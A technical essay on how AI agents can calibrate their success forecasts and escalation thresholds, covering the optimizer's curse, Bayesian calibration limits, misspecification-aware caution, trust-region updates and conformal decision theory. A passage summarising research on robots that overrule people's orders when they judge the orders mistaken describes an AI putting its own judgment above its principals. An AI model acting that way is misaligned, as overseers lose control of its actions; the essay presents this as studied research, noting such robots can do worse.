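Testing the model behind the estimates may not expose the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves that a model can be accurate, and stable when refitted on other data, and still overestimate the results of the options chosen with it.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* sets out, is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with what one would have expected beforehand. If true chances and errors both follow a normal distribution, the corrected estimate is

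m + w × (estimate − m), with w = s²/(s² + e²),

where m is the average true chance, s is the standard deviation of the true chances and e is that of the errors. The noisier the estimate, the closer it moves to the average.

Suppose that m is 0.70 and s is 0.10. The agent has a rough estimate of 0.90 for one approach (e = 0.20) and a careful estimate of 0.80 for another (e = 0.05). The first estimate shrinks to 0.74 and the second to 0.78, so the agent should take the second approach. Raising the threshold to 0.85 instead would have excluded the careful estimate and kept the rough one.

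If all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinking them preserves their order. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the curse is expecting too much from a choice, which may still be the best one available. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on whether the goal is to pick well or to predict how well the pick will do. An agent deciding whether to escalate needs to predict well, because it compares its best option with a fixed alternative.

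Ben-Haim objects that the remedy requires probability distributions, which have to be obtained first. An agent can estimate m and s from hundreds of recorded results on similar tasks, but it has no such record for a new kind of task. Ben-Haim proposes instead setting a minimum acceptable outcome and choosing the option whose estimate can be off by the largest multiple of its usual error before the outcome falls below that minimum. With a minimum of 0.75, the rough estimate has a margin of 0.15/0.20 = 0.75 and the careful one 0.05/0.05 = 1, so this rule also favors the careful one.

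Shrinkage doesn't remove an error that all the estimates share. If ten estimates rely on the same faulty test and are all 0.20 too high, choosing the highest doesn't add to that error. Subtracting the bias corrects this part of the overall error.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) compares shrinkage with stricter acceptance. In the main experiments, a language model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions, scored four rewrites on a small test set and kept the best one if it beat the current version. With 16 test questions, the final version's score exceeded its accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

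Shrinking the measured gains removed most of the average exaggeration over 151 runs with 16 questions. Errors of up to 8.5 points remained in particular settings because the rewrites shared some of their error. Demanding stronger evidence before accepting a rewrite didn't help. A threshold calibrated on earlier runs ended 2.1 points behind keeping whichever version scored higher, though that difference could be chance. A conventional significance test lost 7 points with one model and 12 with another on a question-sorting task. Hu and Tang suggest that the current version's inflated score may already act as a higher threshold for its successors, in which case a stricter rule would be double counting, but they did not isolate this cause.

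Scoring the first and the latest instructions on 64 unused questions worked better. It removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, and it took a tenth as many evaluations as the loop itself.

### Should an agent that beats its forecasts act more?

The argument for correcting a bias applies to underconfidence as well as overconfidence. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises as μ moves away from zero in either direction. An agent that forecasts 0.60 on tasks it would complete 80% of the time should raise its forecasts by 0.20 and start acting on those tasks.

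The threshold already accounts for errors being worse than unnecessary escalations, so that difference is no reason for an agent to be quicker to lower its forecasts than to raise them. Suppose the true chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the agent's forecasts are 0.20 too high, it attempts tasks with true chances between 0.55 and 0.75 that it should escalate, and if they are 0.20 too low, it escalates tasks between 0.75 and 0.95 that it should attempt. Either bias loses an average of 0.08 points per task. Penalizing high forecasts more heavily than low ones would count the harm of errors twice.

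There is a better case for treating good and bad results differently. Because current agents are usually overconfident, a short run of good results is more likely to be luck than a short run of bad ones. An underconfident agent also produces less evidence, since it never sees how the tasks it escalated would have gone. But if an agent always picks the most promising of several options and still beats its forecasts, that is especially good evidence that the forecasts are too low, because picking the option with the highest forecast tends to make results fall short.

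### Measuring both numbers in language models

A language model's decision to escalate may be wrong because of its forecast, its threshold or both. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju separated these two causes in eight models from four families. The models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether lenders would approve loans, whether readers would judge comments toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. After each prediction, the model decided whether to act on it or escalate.

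To find the threshold, the researchers told the model how accurate a simple rule was for that kind of case, such as 91% for loan applicants with high credit scores. They then estimated the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. This implicit threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 81% for the larger of two Qwen3.5 models, and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100%, meaning that on the fitted line they would escalate more than half the time even if they were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. These prompts didn't say how bad an error was compared with escalating, so none of the thresholds was wrong in itself. A threshold of 53% is right if an error is about twice as bad as escalating, and 92% is right if it is about twelve times as bad.

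The researchers inferred each model's forecast by removing the accuracy figure from the prompt and measuring how often the model escalated without it. If it escalated as often as it had when given a figure of 90%, they inferred that it estimated its own accuracy at 90%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). The individual estimates are rough because the method is indirect and some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as the accuracy figure rose.

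Overconfidence and willingness to act were largely unrelated. Mixtral 8x7B estimated its own accuracy at 97%, the highest estimate of the eight models, but it escalated most cases. Correcting its forecasts downward would make it escalate even more, so its threshold would also have to come down unless errors are extremely harmful.

The researchers then tried to move two models to the correct threshold for errors that cost four times as much as escalating, which is 75%. They scored how often each model made the right choice between acting and escalating:

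| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost of an error | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate, but Qwen also escalated less, so its choices were no better. Fine-tuning worked best. The researchers trained Qwen on examples that showed how to read the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. Qwen then chose correctly almost every time, even on film preferences, which were not in its training data.

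When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the trained model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with it. These figures were too high, since at a cost ratio of 4, where the exact figure matters, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. Training had taught the model to apply the threshold but had not improved its forecasts.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and ask for help when even the lowest forecast would not justify it. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven models could answer questions themselves or consult an expert for a deduction in points. At the largest deduction, consulting the expert scored at most −0.5, even when the expert was right, while a wrong answer of the model's own scored 0. Asking was therefore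 always the worse choice, but the models still asked on 21% to 94% of trials. Fine-tuning three of the models cut the points they lost through bad choices by 59% to 87%, but it also made their choices less consistent between situations in which asking had the same expected score.

In three models, adding a table of expected scores to the prompt lowered the accuracy of their own answers by 6 to 36 percentage points. You et al. got better results with a simple rule outside the model that compared the expected scores and picked one of two answers already given. In a test with eight models, this gained 0.18 to 0.27 points per question over the models' own choices. The rule did just as well when it used each model's average accuracy instead of its confidence on each question, so the gain in that test came from comparing the scores properly, not from better discrimination. Such a rule also gives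 operators a single place to correct a bias and to see whether someone has already corrected it.

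## What if the agent's whole model of its situation is wrong?

An agent's results may fall short because its model of the world is wrong, and lowering its forecasts or raising its threshold doesn't correct that model. One might hope that an agent that learns well would notice the error from the shortfall.

A Bayesian agent gives a probability to each hypothesis it considers and revises those probabilities by the laws of probability as results arrive. If it starts out thinking that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then after 12 successes in 20 tasks it will, without outside help, have revised its forecast chance of success on the next task to (12 + 1)/(20 + 2) = 0.59.

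However, Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that such an agent can't doubt its own way of learning. The theorem applies to any forecaster that makes its forecasts one at a time, knows all earlier results, and is coherent, meaning its probabilities obey the laws of probability. The forecaster is certain that the gap between its average forecast and its success rate will shrink toward zero over any endless series of its tasks, as long as the rule for choosing them uses only information available before each result.

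This is because each forecast already takes all earlier results into account, so the forecaster expects the next error to be zero on average, whatever the previous errors were. Dawid imagines a forecaster who each day names a temperature that they think tomorrow's maximum is as likely as not to exceed. If 80% of days turn out hotter than forecast, an onlooker would conclude that the forecasts are too low. But the forecaster sees each day as a toss of a fair coin, so to them a long run of hotter days is no evidence about the next one.

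A wrong model can even pass a simple calibration check. Suppose the agent assumes it has one steady success rate, when it actually succeeds on 90% of tasks that follow a success and 40% of tasks that follow a failure. Its overall success rate is 80%, so its forecasts settle at 0.80 and are calibrated. With a threshold of 0.75, it attempts every task, although attempting one after a failure loses 2.4 points on average and escalating loses 1. Dawid suggests checking only events that follow a particular result, which would expose the error. But the agent would see no reason to run this check, because it is certain that it would pass.

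Dawid answers that forecasters should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as they would treat a medical diagnosis program, which people modify or discard when its predictions conflict with reality. A forecaster who does this is incoherent, because they are reacting to something they had given a probability of zero. Dawid concedes that the incoherent forecaster may do no better. In a comment printed with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane objected that a complete set of probabilities would already include a response to every possible piece of news, leaving nothing to react to, though he added that nobody could write down such a set.

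Dawid doubted, but did not rule out, that a coherent forecaster could take its own record into account and be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985) showed that none can, because the true chances may depend on the forecasts. For example, tasks forecast at 0.80 might succeed 30% of the time, and tasks forecast at 0.30 might succeed 80% of the time. An agent that lowered its forecasts from 0.80 to 0.30 would then underestimate its success rate instead of overestimating it.

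The people who run an agent don't have this problem because they can test its forecasts without sharing its certainty, as a skeptic does when betting against it.

### Using one's own track record

Philosophers have found the same problem in people who doubt their own judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a doctor who has just diagnosed an embolism when someone points out that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. Presumably she should become less confident. But suppose she is more than 99% sure of the diagnosis and knows that she is. She can't coherently also think there is a 5% chance that she is this confident and wrong, because then she would be at most 95% sure. She can contradict herself, lower her confidence without a justification, or ignore the evidence that she is tired.

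Roush (2009), in *Second guessing*, escapes by rejecting the assumption that rational people must always endorse their current degree of belief. The rule, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt*, separates how confident someone is from how often claims held with that confidence turn out to be true:

P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y.

The rule separates an agent's confidence from the objective probability of success. Suppose an agent is 0.80 confident of success and learns that it succeeds 60% of the time when it is that confident. It should lower its confidence to 0.60. The agent can treat its track record as evidence because it represents its reliability separately from its confidence. *Bayesian Re‐Calibration* (Roush, 2017) extends the rule to uncertain track records. An agent that is 75% sure its success rate at this forecast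 is 0.60, and otherwise thinks it is 0.80, would forecast 0.65.

Calibrationism is the view that confidence should match expected reliability. The main objection is that it discards evidence about the case at hand. Suppose two doctors with equally good records look at the same scan, and one reads it correctly while the other misreads it. Under calibrationism, they should be equally confident in their opposite diagnoses, although the scan supports only one. Sliwa and Horowitz (2015), in *Respecting All the Evidence*, argue that people should instead calibrate to what their evidence supports, regardless of what they concluded from it. This advice is hard to follow for someone who may be misreading the evidence.

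The objection also applies to software agents, such as the one whose corrected forecast was still the same for routine tasks and unfamiliar code. Roush's correction is the same whatever caused the miscalibration, so it is easy to apply but doesn't fix a wrong model.

### Caution that depends on fit

Economists have tried letting an agent keep its models but trust them less when they fit badly. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where an agent doesn't know which of its candidate models is right, from misspecification, where none of them is. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) works out how an agent might choose if it regards all its models as approximations. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) makes the agent's distrust depend on its results.

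Lanzani's agent starts with a set of candidate models, each of which gives the probability of every outcome for every action. It assigns them weights and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. An agent that fully trusted its candidates would then choose the action with the highest expected payoff. Lanzani's agent instead imagines an opponent who can alter the probabilities to hurt it, but who pays for every alteration. Under a candidate q, an action is worth

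the minimum over p of { expected payoff under p + R(p‖q)/λ }.

Here p is the altered model, and R(p‖q) is the relative entropy, a measure of how badly q fits data from p. The caution setting, λ, controls the penalty for alterations. When λ is close to zero, the penalty is so large that the opponent makes almost no alterations, and the agent maximizes its expected payoff as usual. When λ is very large, the penalty almost disappears, and the agent judges each action by its worst possible outcome. Under this rule, called the robust-control criterion, the agent averages these values over its candidates, using their weights, and takes the action with the highest average.

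After t rounds, the agent sets its caution to

λ = LLR/(c × t).

LLR, the log-likelihood ratio, compares how probable the results are under the best-fitting candidate with how probable they are under the best-fitting model of any kind. It is zero if a candidate fits as well as any model could. Dividing it by t gives the average misfit per round. A larger tolerance c means less caution for the same misfit.

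All the candidates share one λ. Lanzani points out that giving each one its own λ would count the evidence twice, because Bayes' rule already reduces the weight of candidates that fit the evidence badly.

### Betting on a coin

Lanzani uses a coin to illustrate the danger of trusting one's models. Each round, an agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong one loses 1, and staying out pays 0. The agent considers two models, one in which the chance of heads is 0.9 and another in which it is 0.4. The true chance is 0.6.

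An ordinary Bayesian agent settles on 0.4 because it fits the tosses better. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, an agent that began with equal weights favors 0.4 by about ten billion to one. It bets on tails and expects to gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per toss, but loses 0.2. Further tosses only make it more certain of 0.4.

The misfit of the 0.4 model is

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.6) = 0.2 × ln 1.5 ≈ 0.081

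per toss, so the agent's caution approaches 0.2 × ln 1.5/c. To find how much caution would make it stay out, one can solve the opponent's problem. A bet on tails is then worth

−(1/λ) × ln(0.6 × e^(−λ) + 0.4 × e^λ).

This is positive only if the expression inside the logarithm is below 1. Writing z for e^λ, the condition becomes 0.4z² − z + 0.6 < 0, which holds when z is between 1 and 1.5. The critical level of caution is therefore ln 1.5, or about 0.405. The agent reaches it when 0.2/c is at least 1, so it stays out if c is at most 0.2 (at exactly 0.2, it is indifferent). At the critical level, the opponent's altered coin lands heads 60% of the time, which matches the true probability.

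Staying out is safe but not optimal, because a bet on heads would gain 0.2 per toss. The agent can't discover this by becoming more cautious, because it would need a better candidate model.

The rows below vary the true coin to show what this kind of caution responds to. In every row, the agent settles on the 0.4 model and expects to gain 0.20 by betting on tails. Its tolerance c is 0.15.

| True chance of heads | Real gain from betting on tails | Long-run λ | Decision |
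|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | +0.60 | 0.61 | Stay out |
| 0.40 | +0.20 | 0 | Bet on tails |
| 0.45 | +0.10 | 0.03 | Bet on tails |
| 0.55 | −0.10 | 0.30 | Bet on tails |
| 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.54 | Stay out |

With the 0.20 coin, the agent gives up an excellent bet because its results are too good to fit its model. Unlike a shortfall, the LLR measures surprise whether results are better or worse than predicted. With the 0.55 coin, the agent keeps losing because the misfit is too small to stop it. Lowering c to 0.11 would fix that, but the agent would then also refuse to bet on a coin that lands heads 25% of the time, where betting on tails gains 0.50.

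### Too lenient and too demanding

Lanzani's Proposition 1 gives this rule two guarantees if one candidate fits best whatever the agent does and a continuity condition holds. For any margin, however small, some value of c achieves both. Even if every candidate is wrong, the agent's long-run average payoff is at most that margin below what it could have secured against the worst outcomes. If a candidate is right or nearly right, the agent's average is within that margin of the best possible. The value of c depends on the problem, so operators can't copy it from one task to another.

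Rules that are always more lenient or always more demanding can't offer both guarantees in every such problem. A lenient agent attributes too much of the misfit to luck, and its caution becomes negligible compared with the average misfit. Theorem 1 describes where each type of agent ends up if its models are wrong and it settles on one action. The lenient agent settles on an action that is best under its best-fitting models, like the Bayesian who keeps betting on tails.

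An over-demanding agent expects frequencies to match its models too soon, an error psychologists call belief in the law of small numbers. It might, for example, divide the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) by √t instead of by ct. Any lasting misfit then makes its caution grow without limit, until it judges each action by its worst possible outcome. If a coin lands heads 45% of the time, after roughly 6,000 tosses the agent would abandon a bet that gains an average of 0.10 per toss.

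An agent that follows Lanzani's rule settles on an action that is best at a moderate level of caution. The remaining misfit between its candidate models and its results determines that level. If one of the models correctly describes the results of the action it settles on, its caution fades to zero.

More caution can correct a mistake or make it worse. People who treat a progressive income tax as a flat one overestimate what they keep from extra work, so they work too much. Distrusting their model makes them work less, which helps. Lanzani cites a study by Rees-Jones and Taubinsky in which about 40% of people held such beliefs but 20% fewer acted on them. This fits the theory, though Lanzani knows of no experiment that tests it directly. By contrast, a buyer already bids too little if they overlook that higher bids tend to win better goods. Distrust makes bidding look even less attractive,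 because only a bid of zero has a certain payoff.

### Cycles and missing evidence

The agent may also never settle on one policy. Lanzani's example is a central bank whose models leave out the fact that an aggressive policy makes inflation more variable. Under a conservative policy the models fit well, so the bank's concern fades and it tries the aggressive policy. The models then fit badly, so its concern grows and it returns to the conservative policy. If c is small enough, the bank keeps switching forever, although the share of time it spends on each policy can still converge.

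The coin game produces the same cycle if the agent sees a toss only when it bets. While it stays out, its models correctly predict that nothing will happen, so its average misfit falls. Suppose c is 0.1 and the agent has settled on the 0.4 model. It stays out when it has bet in more than half of all rounds and returns when it has bet in fewer than half. In the long run it bets half the time and loses an average of 0.1 per round. An agent that escalates after bad results could make the same mistake if it counted escalated tasks as correct predictions. Averaging the misfit over attempted tasks alone would prevent this, but an agent that had stopped attempting tasks would then get no new evidence that could lead it to resume.

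Lanzani's guarantees don't cover bandit problems, in which an agent learns about an option only by choosing it. In one example, a risky option gains 0.7 per round on average under one model and loses 0.9 under another, while the safe option yields 0. An agent that considers the two models equally likely expects the risky option to lose 0.1 per round, so it never tries it. If the favorable model is true, the agent misses out on 0.7 per round forever, even though one of its models is exactly right. Changing how cautious it is can't help, since even an ordinary Bayesian that looks only one round ahead would choose the safe option. An agent that cares enough about future rounds would try the risky option to learn which model is true.

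### Robots that notice a bad model

Robots that move around people need to recognize a bad model within seconds. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner that predicts where a person will walk from an assumed goal. The planner assumes the probability of each step is proportional to e^(β × value), where the value measures how well the step serves that goal. The number β represents the robot's confidence in this model. The planner predicts a nearly direct path when β is high and treats every step as equally likely when β is zero.

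The robot considers several values of β and updates their probabilities after each step. Suppose that walking straight ahead has a value of 0 and stepping aside has a value of −1. The chance of a sidestep is about 5% if β is 3 and 48% if β is 0.1. If the robot starts by treating these two values of β as equally likely, a single sidestep makes 0.1 ten times as likely as 3. The robot's predictions then cover a wider area, so it keeps further away from the person. If the person returns to the expected path, its confidence recovers.

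Fisac and colleagues demonstrated the method with a small quadcopter flying near a walking person. A person might, for instance, walk around a spill that the robot doesn't know about. A robot whose confidence is always high could come too close, and one whose confidence is always low would make needless detours.

This robot is still a coherent Bayesian, and Dawid's theorem still applies to it. It copes better than the coin bettor because one of its hypotheses is that its picture of the person's goal is almost useless. That hypothesis is crude because it treats the person as moving almost at random, even if they are walking purposefully toward a door the robot doesn't know about.

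*A Scalable Framework for Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to several robots and several people. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human–Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar idea to robot arms that learn when people push them. If none of the goals the robot considers can explain a push, the robot learns less from that push, which keeps it from becoming confident in a wrong goal.

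A robot that doubts its model can also defer to a person. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies robots that infer what a person wants from their orders. People sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences, so a robot with a good model can do better by occasionally overruling an order. A robot whose model omits something the person cares about overrules too often, and can do worse than one that always obeys.

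To detect that its model is wrong, the robot obeys at first and keeps track of which orders it would have overruled. A robot with a good model should want to obey early on, when it knows little about the person except their orders. If it would have overruled many of these early orders, it concludes that its model is missing something and continues to obey. Including irrelevant considerations in the model makes the robot more obedient, whereas omitting relevant ones makes it less obedient. A designer who is unsure what people care about therefore has reason to include too many considerations rather than too few.

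## How do algorithms adjust caution after each result?

Fisac and colleagues tested a flying robot that used probabilities to decide how far to trust its model. Many simpler algorithms keep a single number that sets how cautious they are and change it a little after each result. Some of the oldest come from numerical optimization, where a program searches for the lowest point of a function.

### Trust regions

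A trust-region program builds a simple model of the function around its current point, usually a quadratic curve with the same height, slope and curvature as the function has there. The model may be badly wrong further away, so the program trusts it only within a limited distance, the radius. It takes the step within that radius that the model predicts will lower the function most, and then calculates

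ratio = actual reduction ÷ predicted reduction.

A ratio below 1 means the step fell short of the prediction. Nocedal and Wright's textbook chapter *Trust-Region Methods* gives the standard cut-offs. If the ratio is below 0.25, the program cuts the radius to a quarter. If the ratio is above 0.75 and the step reached the edge of the region, the program doubles the radius, up to a fixed maximum. Otherwise it leaves the radius unchanged. A step that stopped short of the edge gives no reason to enlarge the region, because the radius wasn't limiting the step. *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) uses the same numbers.

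Suppose the program is minimizing √(1 + x²), which has its minimum of 1 at x = 0. It starts at x = 2, where the function is about 2.24, with a radius of 8. The model predicts that moving 8 to the left will lower the function by 4.29, but the function rises by 3.85. The ratio of actual to predicted reduction is therefore −0.90, so the program stays at x = 2 and cuts the radius to 2. The model then predicts a reduction of 1.61 from moving 2 to the left, and the actual reduction is 1.24, a ratio of 0.77. The program accepts this step, which happens to land on the minimum, and doubles the radius.

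The exact cut-offs matter for speed. Gould, Orban and colleagues (2005), in *Sensitivity of trust-region algorithms to their parameters*, tried 3,960 combinations of cut-offs and factors on 24 test problems. A common choice, which halves the step limit below 0.25 and doubles it above 0.75, needed 20.6 steps on average. The worst combination needed 47 and the best 14.8. The best one enlarged the region only when the ratio was at least 0.99, but then allowed steps 3.5 times as long as the last. It shrank the region only when the ratio was at most about 0.01. A step that achieved 30% of the predicted improvement therefore changed nothing. For these programs, even a large shortfall was a poor reason for caution as long as the step made some progress. (The best of 3,960 settings on 24 problems probably owes part of its lead to luck, by the optimizer's curse.)

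The choice of numbers matters much less for whether the program reaches a solution at all. Rieussec and Bastin (2026) show in *Structural conditions on trust-region radius updates. Part I* that, given standard assumptions about the function and the models, any rule for updating the radius leads to points where the slope approaches zero if it meets three conditions. The radius must shrink by at least a fixed factor after a poor ratio. It may grow by at most a fixed factor after a good one. It must also not become too small while the function still slopes, because a program that grew too cautious would stall before the slope levelled out.

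*A consistently adaptive trust-region method* (2024) describes smooth functions on which every method that relies on the ratio is slow. On these functions, making the tolerance ten times stricter can require 100 times as many steps. To fix this, the paper proposes requiring a larger reduction from long steps that end on a steep slope.

Caution works well in these algorithms for two reasons that may not hold for an AI agent. First, a failed step wastes only computing time, because the program can stay where it was, but an agent that has sent a wrong email can't take it back. Second, the algorithm's model is more accurate over smaller steps. If the model has the right slope and curvature, halving a small step cuts its error to roughly an eighth. An agent's forecasts, however, may be just as inflated on small tasks as on large ones.

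### Adaptive conformal inference

Trust-region programs measure their results exactly, but forecasters of weather or share prices deal with noise and often give a range instead of a single number. Conformal methods set the width of that range from past errors. If 90% of past temperature forecasts were within 3 degrees, a range of 3 degrees either way should contain about 90% of future temperatures, provided the future resembles the past.

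Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed that proviso by changing the width after every result. The forecaster keeps a working miss rate, a, and makes the range wide enough to have covered a share 1 − a of past errors. After each outcome it sets

a_next = a + γ(target − miss),

where miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and the γ of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers a by 0.0045, which widens the next range. A hit raises a by 0.0005, so nine hits undo one miss.

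This works because a can't drift far. If a falls below 0, the range becomes infinite and can't miss, so a rises again. If a exceeds 1, the range is empty and always misses, so a falls. Adding up all the changes shows that after T results, the observed miss rate differs from the target by at most 181/T in this example. The guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent has chosen. But it needs many results to become useful, since it allows a gap of 18 percentage points after 1,000 results and 1.8 after 10,000.

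In practice the method did much better than its guarantee. Gibbs and Candès predicted the volatility of 12 stocks and published detailed results for four where a fixed setting clearly failed. One was the mortgage company Fannie Mae, whose volatility repeatedly fell outside the fixed setting's ranges during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, coverage over two-year periods stayed as close to 90% as one would expect from chance alone.

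### Conformal decision theory

A range that contains the truth 90% of the time doesn't tell an agent what to do. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, skip the range and adjust the decisions directly. Their agent has a caution setting, λ, which might be the weight a robot gives to keeping away from people, or an agent's action threshold. After each decision it receives a loss between 0 and 1 and sets

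λ_next = λ + η(loss − ε),

where ε is the risk target and η is the step size. (Their theorem has the signs reversed, because they let a lower λ mean more caution.)

Suppose ε is 0.05, η is 0.1, a failure is a loss of 1 and a success is a loss of 0. A failure adds 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 to λ, and a success removes 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so 19 successes cancel one failure. An agent that fails on exactly one task in 20 ends up as cautious as it began, and one that fails more often becomes more cautious.

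The rule can only control losses if caution reduces them. Lekeufack and colleagues call a family of decision rules *eventually safe* if there is a setting λ_safe and a number of steps K such that whenever λ stays at or above λ_safe for K steps in a row, the average loss over those steps is at most ε_safe, whatever happens in the world. The theorem also requires ε_safe to be no higher than the risk target ε. K can be more than 1 because caution may take time to work. For example, a robot heading toward a crowd can't change course instantly. For an agent that can hand every task to a perfectly reliable person, K is 1.

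The proof starts by adding up the updates. The intermediate values of λ cancel (mathematicians call such a sum telescoping), which leaves

λ_(t+1) = λ_1 + η × (total loss − ε × t).

Dividing by ηt and rearranging gives

average loss = ε + (λ_(t+1) − λ_1)/(ηt).

The average loss can therefore stay well above the target only if λ keeps growing, and eventual safety prevents that. No single step can raise λ by as much as η. To pass λ_safe + Kη for the first time, λ must have been above λ_safe throughout the previous K steps. But the average loss over those K steps was at most ε, so λ can't have ended them higher than it started. It therefore never passes λ_safe + Kη. Putting this ceiling into the formula gives

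average loss ≤ ε + ((λ_safe − λ_1)/η + K)/t

for every t from K onward, as long as λ starts no more than η above λ_safe.

With a starting λ of 0, a λ_safe of 1 and K = 1, the bound on the failure rate after t tasks is 0.05 + 11/t, which is 0.16 after 100 tasks and 0.061 after 1,000. The worst possible case comes very close to this bound. If the agent fails its first 11 tasks, λ reaches 1.045 and the agent is safe for the next ten. After that, it can fail one task in every 20. Over 1,000 tasks it would fail 60 times, and the bound works out to 61.

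An operator can avoid the early failures by starting the agent at full caution. With a starting λ of 1.1, the extra term is (1 − 1.1)/0.1 + 1 = 0, so the average loss never exceeds 0.05, but the agent has to complete 21 tasks at a safe setting before it gets any freedom.

### A robot, a conveyor belt and a trader

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the rule in three simulations. In one, a robot had to cross a busy area in a video from the Stanford Drone Dataset, which records how pedestrians move. A higher λ made the robot stay farther from where it predicted people would walk. The target was an average distance of at least 2 meters from the nearest person. For comparison, another robot used adaptive conformal inference to put ranges around its predictions and planned a path that avoided those ranges.

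| Method | Step size | Time to goal | Collision | Closest distance | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caution | – | 8.6 s | Yes | 0.16 m | 4.1 m |
| Prediction ranges | 0.1 | 24.7 s | Yes | 0.79 m | 4.8 m |
| Adjusted λ | 50 | 20.0 s | Yes | 0.61 m | 3.3 m |
| Adjusted λ | 100 | 17.4 s | No | 1.14 m | 3.8 m |
| Adjusted λ | 1,000 | 16.2 s | No | 1.27 m | 3.6 m |
| Constant high caution | – | Never arrived | No | 2.27 m | 6.3 m |

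(Step sizes depend on the scale of the number they adjust, so those of the two adaptive methods aren't comparable.)

At a step size of 50, λ rose too slowly when people approached, and the robot collided with someone. At 100 and above, the robot arrived safely and sooner than one that used prediction ranges. The second robot's ranges expanded whenever it mispredicted anyone, including people far away who weren't in its path. The ranges sometimes grew so large that no path avoided them, so the robot stood still and pedestrians ran into it.

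However, all the robots, including the ones that collided, kept an average distance of more than 2 meters. The average distance, which the theorem controls, therefore didn't separate the safe runs from the unsafe ones. The other robots avoided collisions because λ rose quickly enough at the right moments, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. The test also covered only one scene, with one starting point and one goal.

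In the second simulation, a robot picked items from a conveyor belt and had to keep failed grasps at or below 5%. It tried to pick about 10 × √speed items per round, and each attempt failed with probability 0.2 × speed, where speed ran from 0 to 1. The robot didn't know these formulas. Under them, the right speed is 0.25, at which it would pick 4.75 items per round. At full speed it would pick 8 and fail on 20% of its attempts, so meeting the target reduces output by about 40%. Over 1,000 runs of 2,000 rounds, the rule did as well as a method that was given the right speed. An algorithm that tried to maximize successful grasps exceeded the 5% limit. So did one that tried to minimize failures, because it learned too slowly.

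The third simulation was a trading agent that could buy a stock, bet against it or do nothing every hour for five years. Its losing trades could total at most 25% per year, with no offset for winning trades. The rule kept losses at the limit both when the agent's predictions were slightly useful (a correlation of 0.1 with actual returns) and when they were worse than useless (−0.05). With the useful predictions, the rule earned more than every other strategy except one that traded on every prediction and broke the limit. An agent that used adaptive conformal inference with 90% coverage lost much less than the limit allowed but also missed gains. With the bad predictions, the rule limited losses but did not earn the highest return. The agent had no way to improve its model, like Lanzani's coin bettor.

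In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) applied the same rule to language-model agents and found that violation rates closely matched the targets.

### Safe on average

The guarantee covers the average over all decisions, so some decisions can be dangerous even when it holds. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) gives the example of a treatment policy that is safe on average but not when it recommends surgery, and argues that each kind of action needs its own guarantee.

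The twenty-task agent shows how misleading the average loss can be. Suppose it acts when its forecast is at least λ, its action threshold. It forecasts 0.80 on every task and succeeds on 60% of those it attempts. Its operators set ε to 0.05 and count an escalated task as a loss of 0. After a failure, λ tends to rise above 0.80, and the agent escalates until λ has drifted back down. In the long run, it fails on 5% of all tasks, as the theorem guarantees. Since 40% of its attempts fail, it must attempt only one task in eight.

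If an error loses 4 points and an escalation loses 1, the agent shouldn't attempt any of the tasks. Under the rule, it loses an average of 1.075 points per task, compared with 1 if it escalated them all. If its forecasts were right and it succeeded on 80% of its attempts, the rule would let it attempt only one task in four. It would then lose 0.95 points per task, compared with 0.8 if it attempted them all. The rule allows too many attempts in the first case and too few in the second because it uses the target without accounting for the points lost to errors and escalations.

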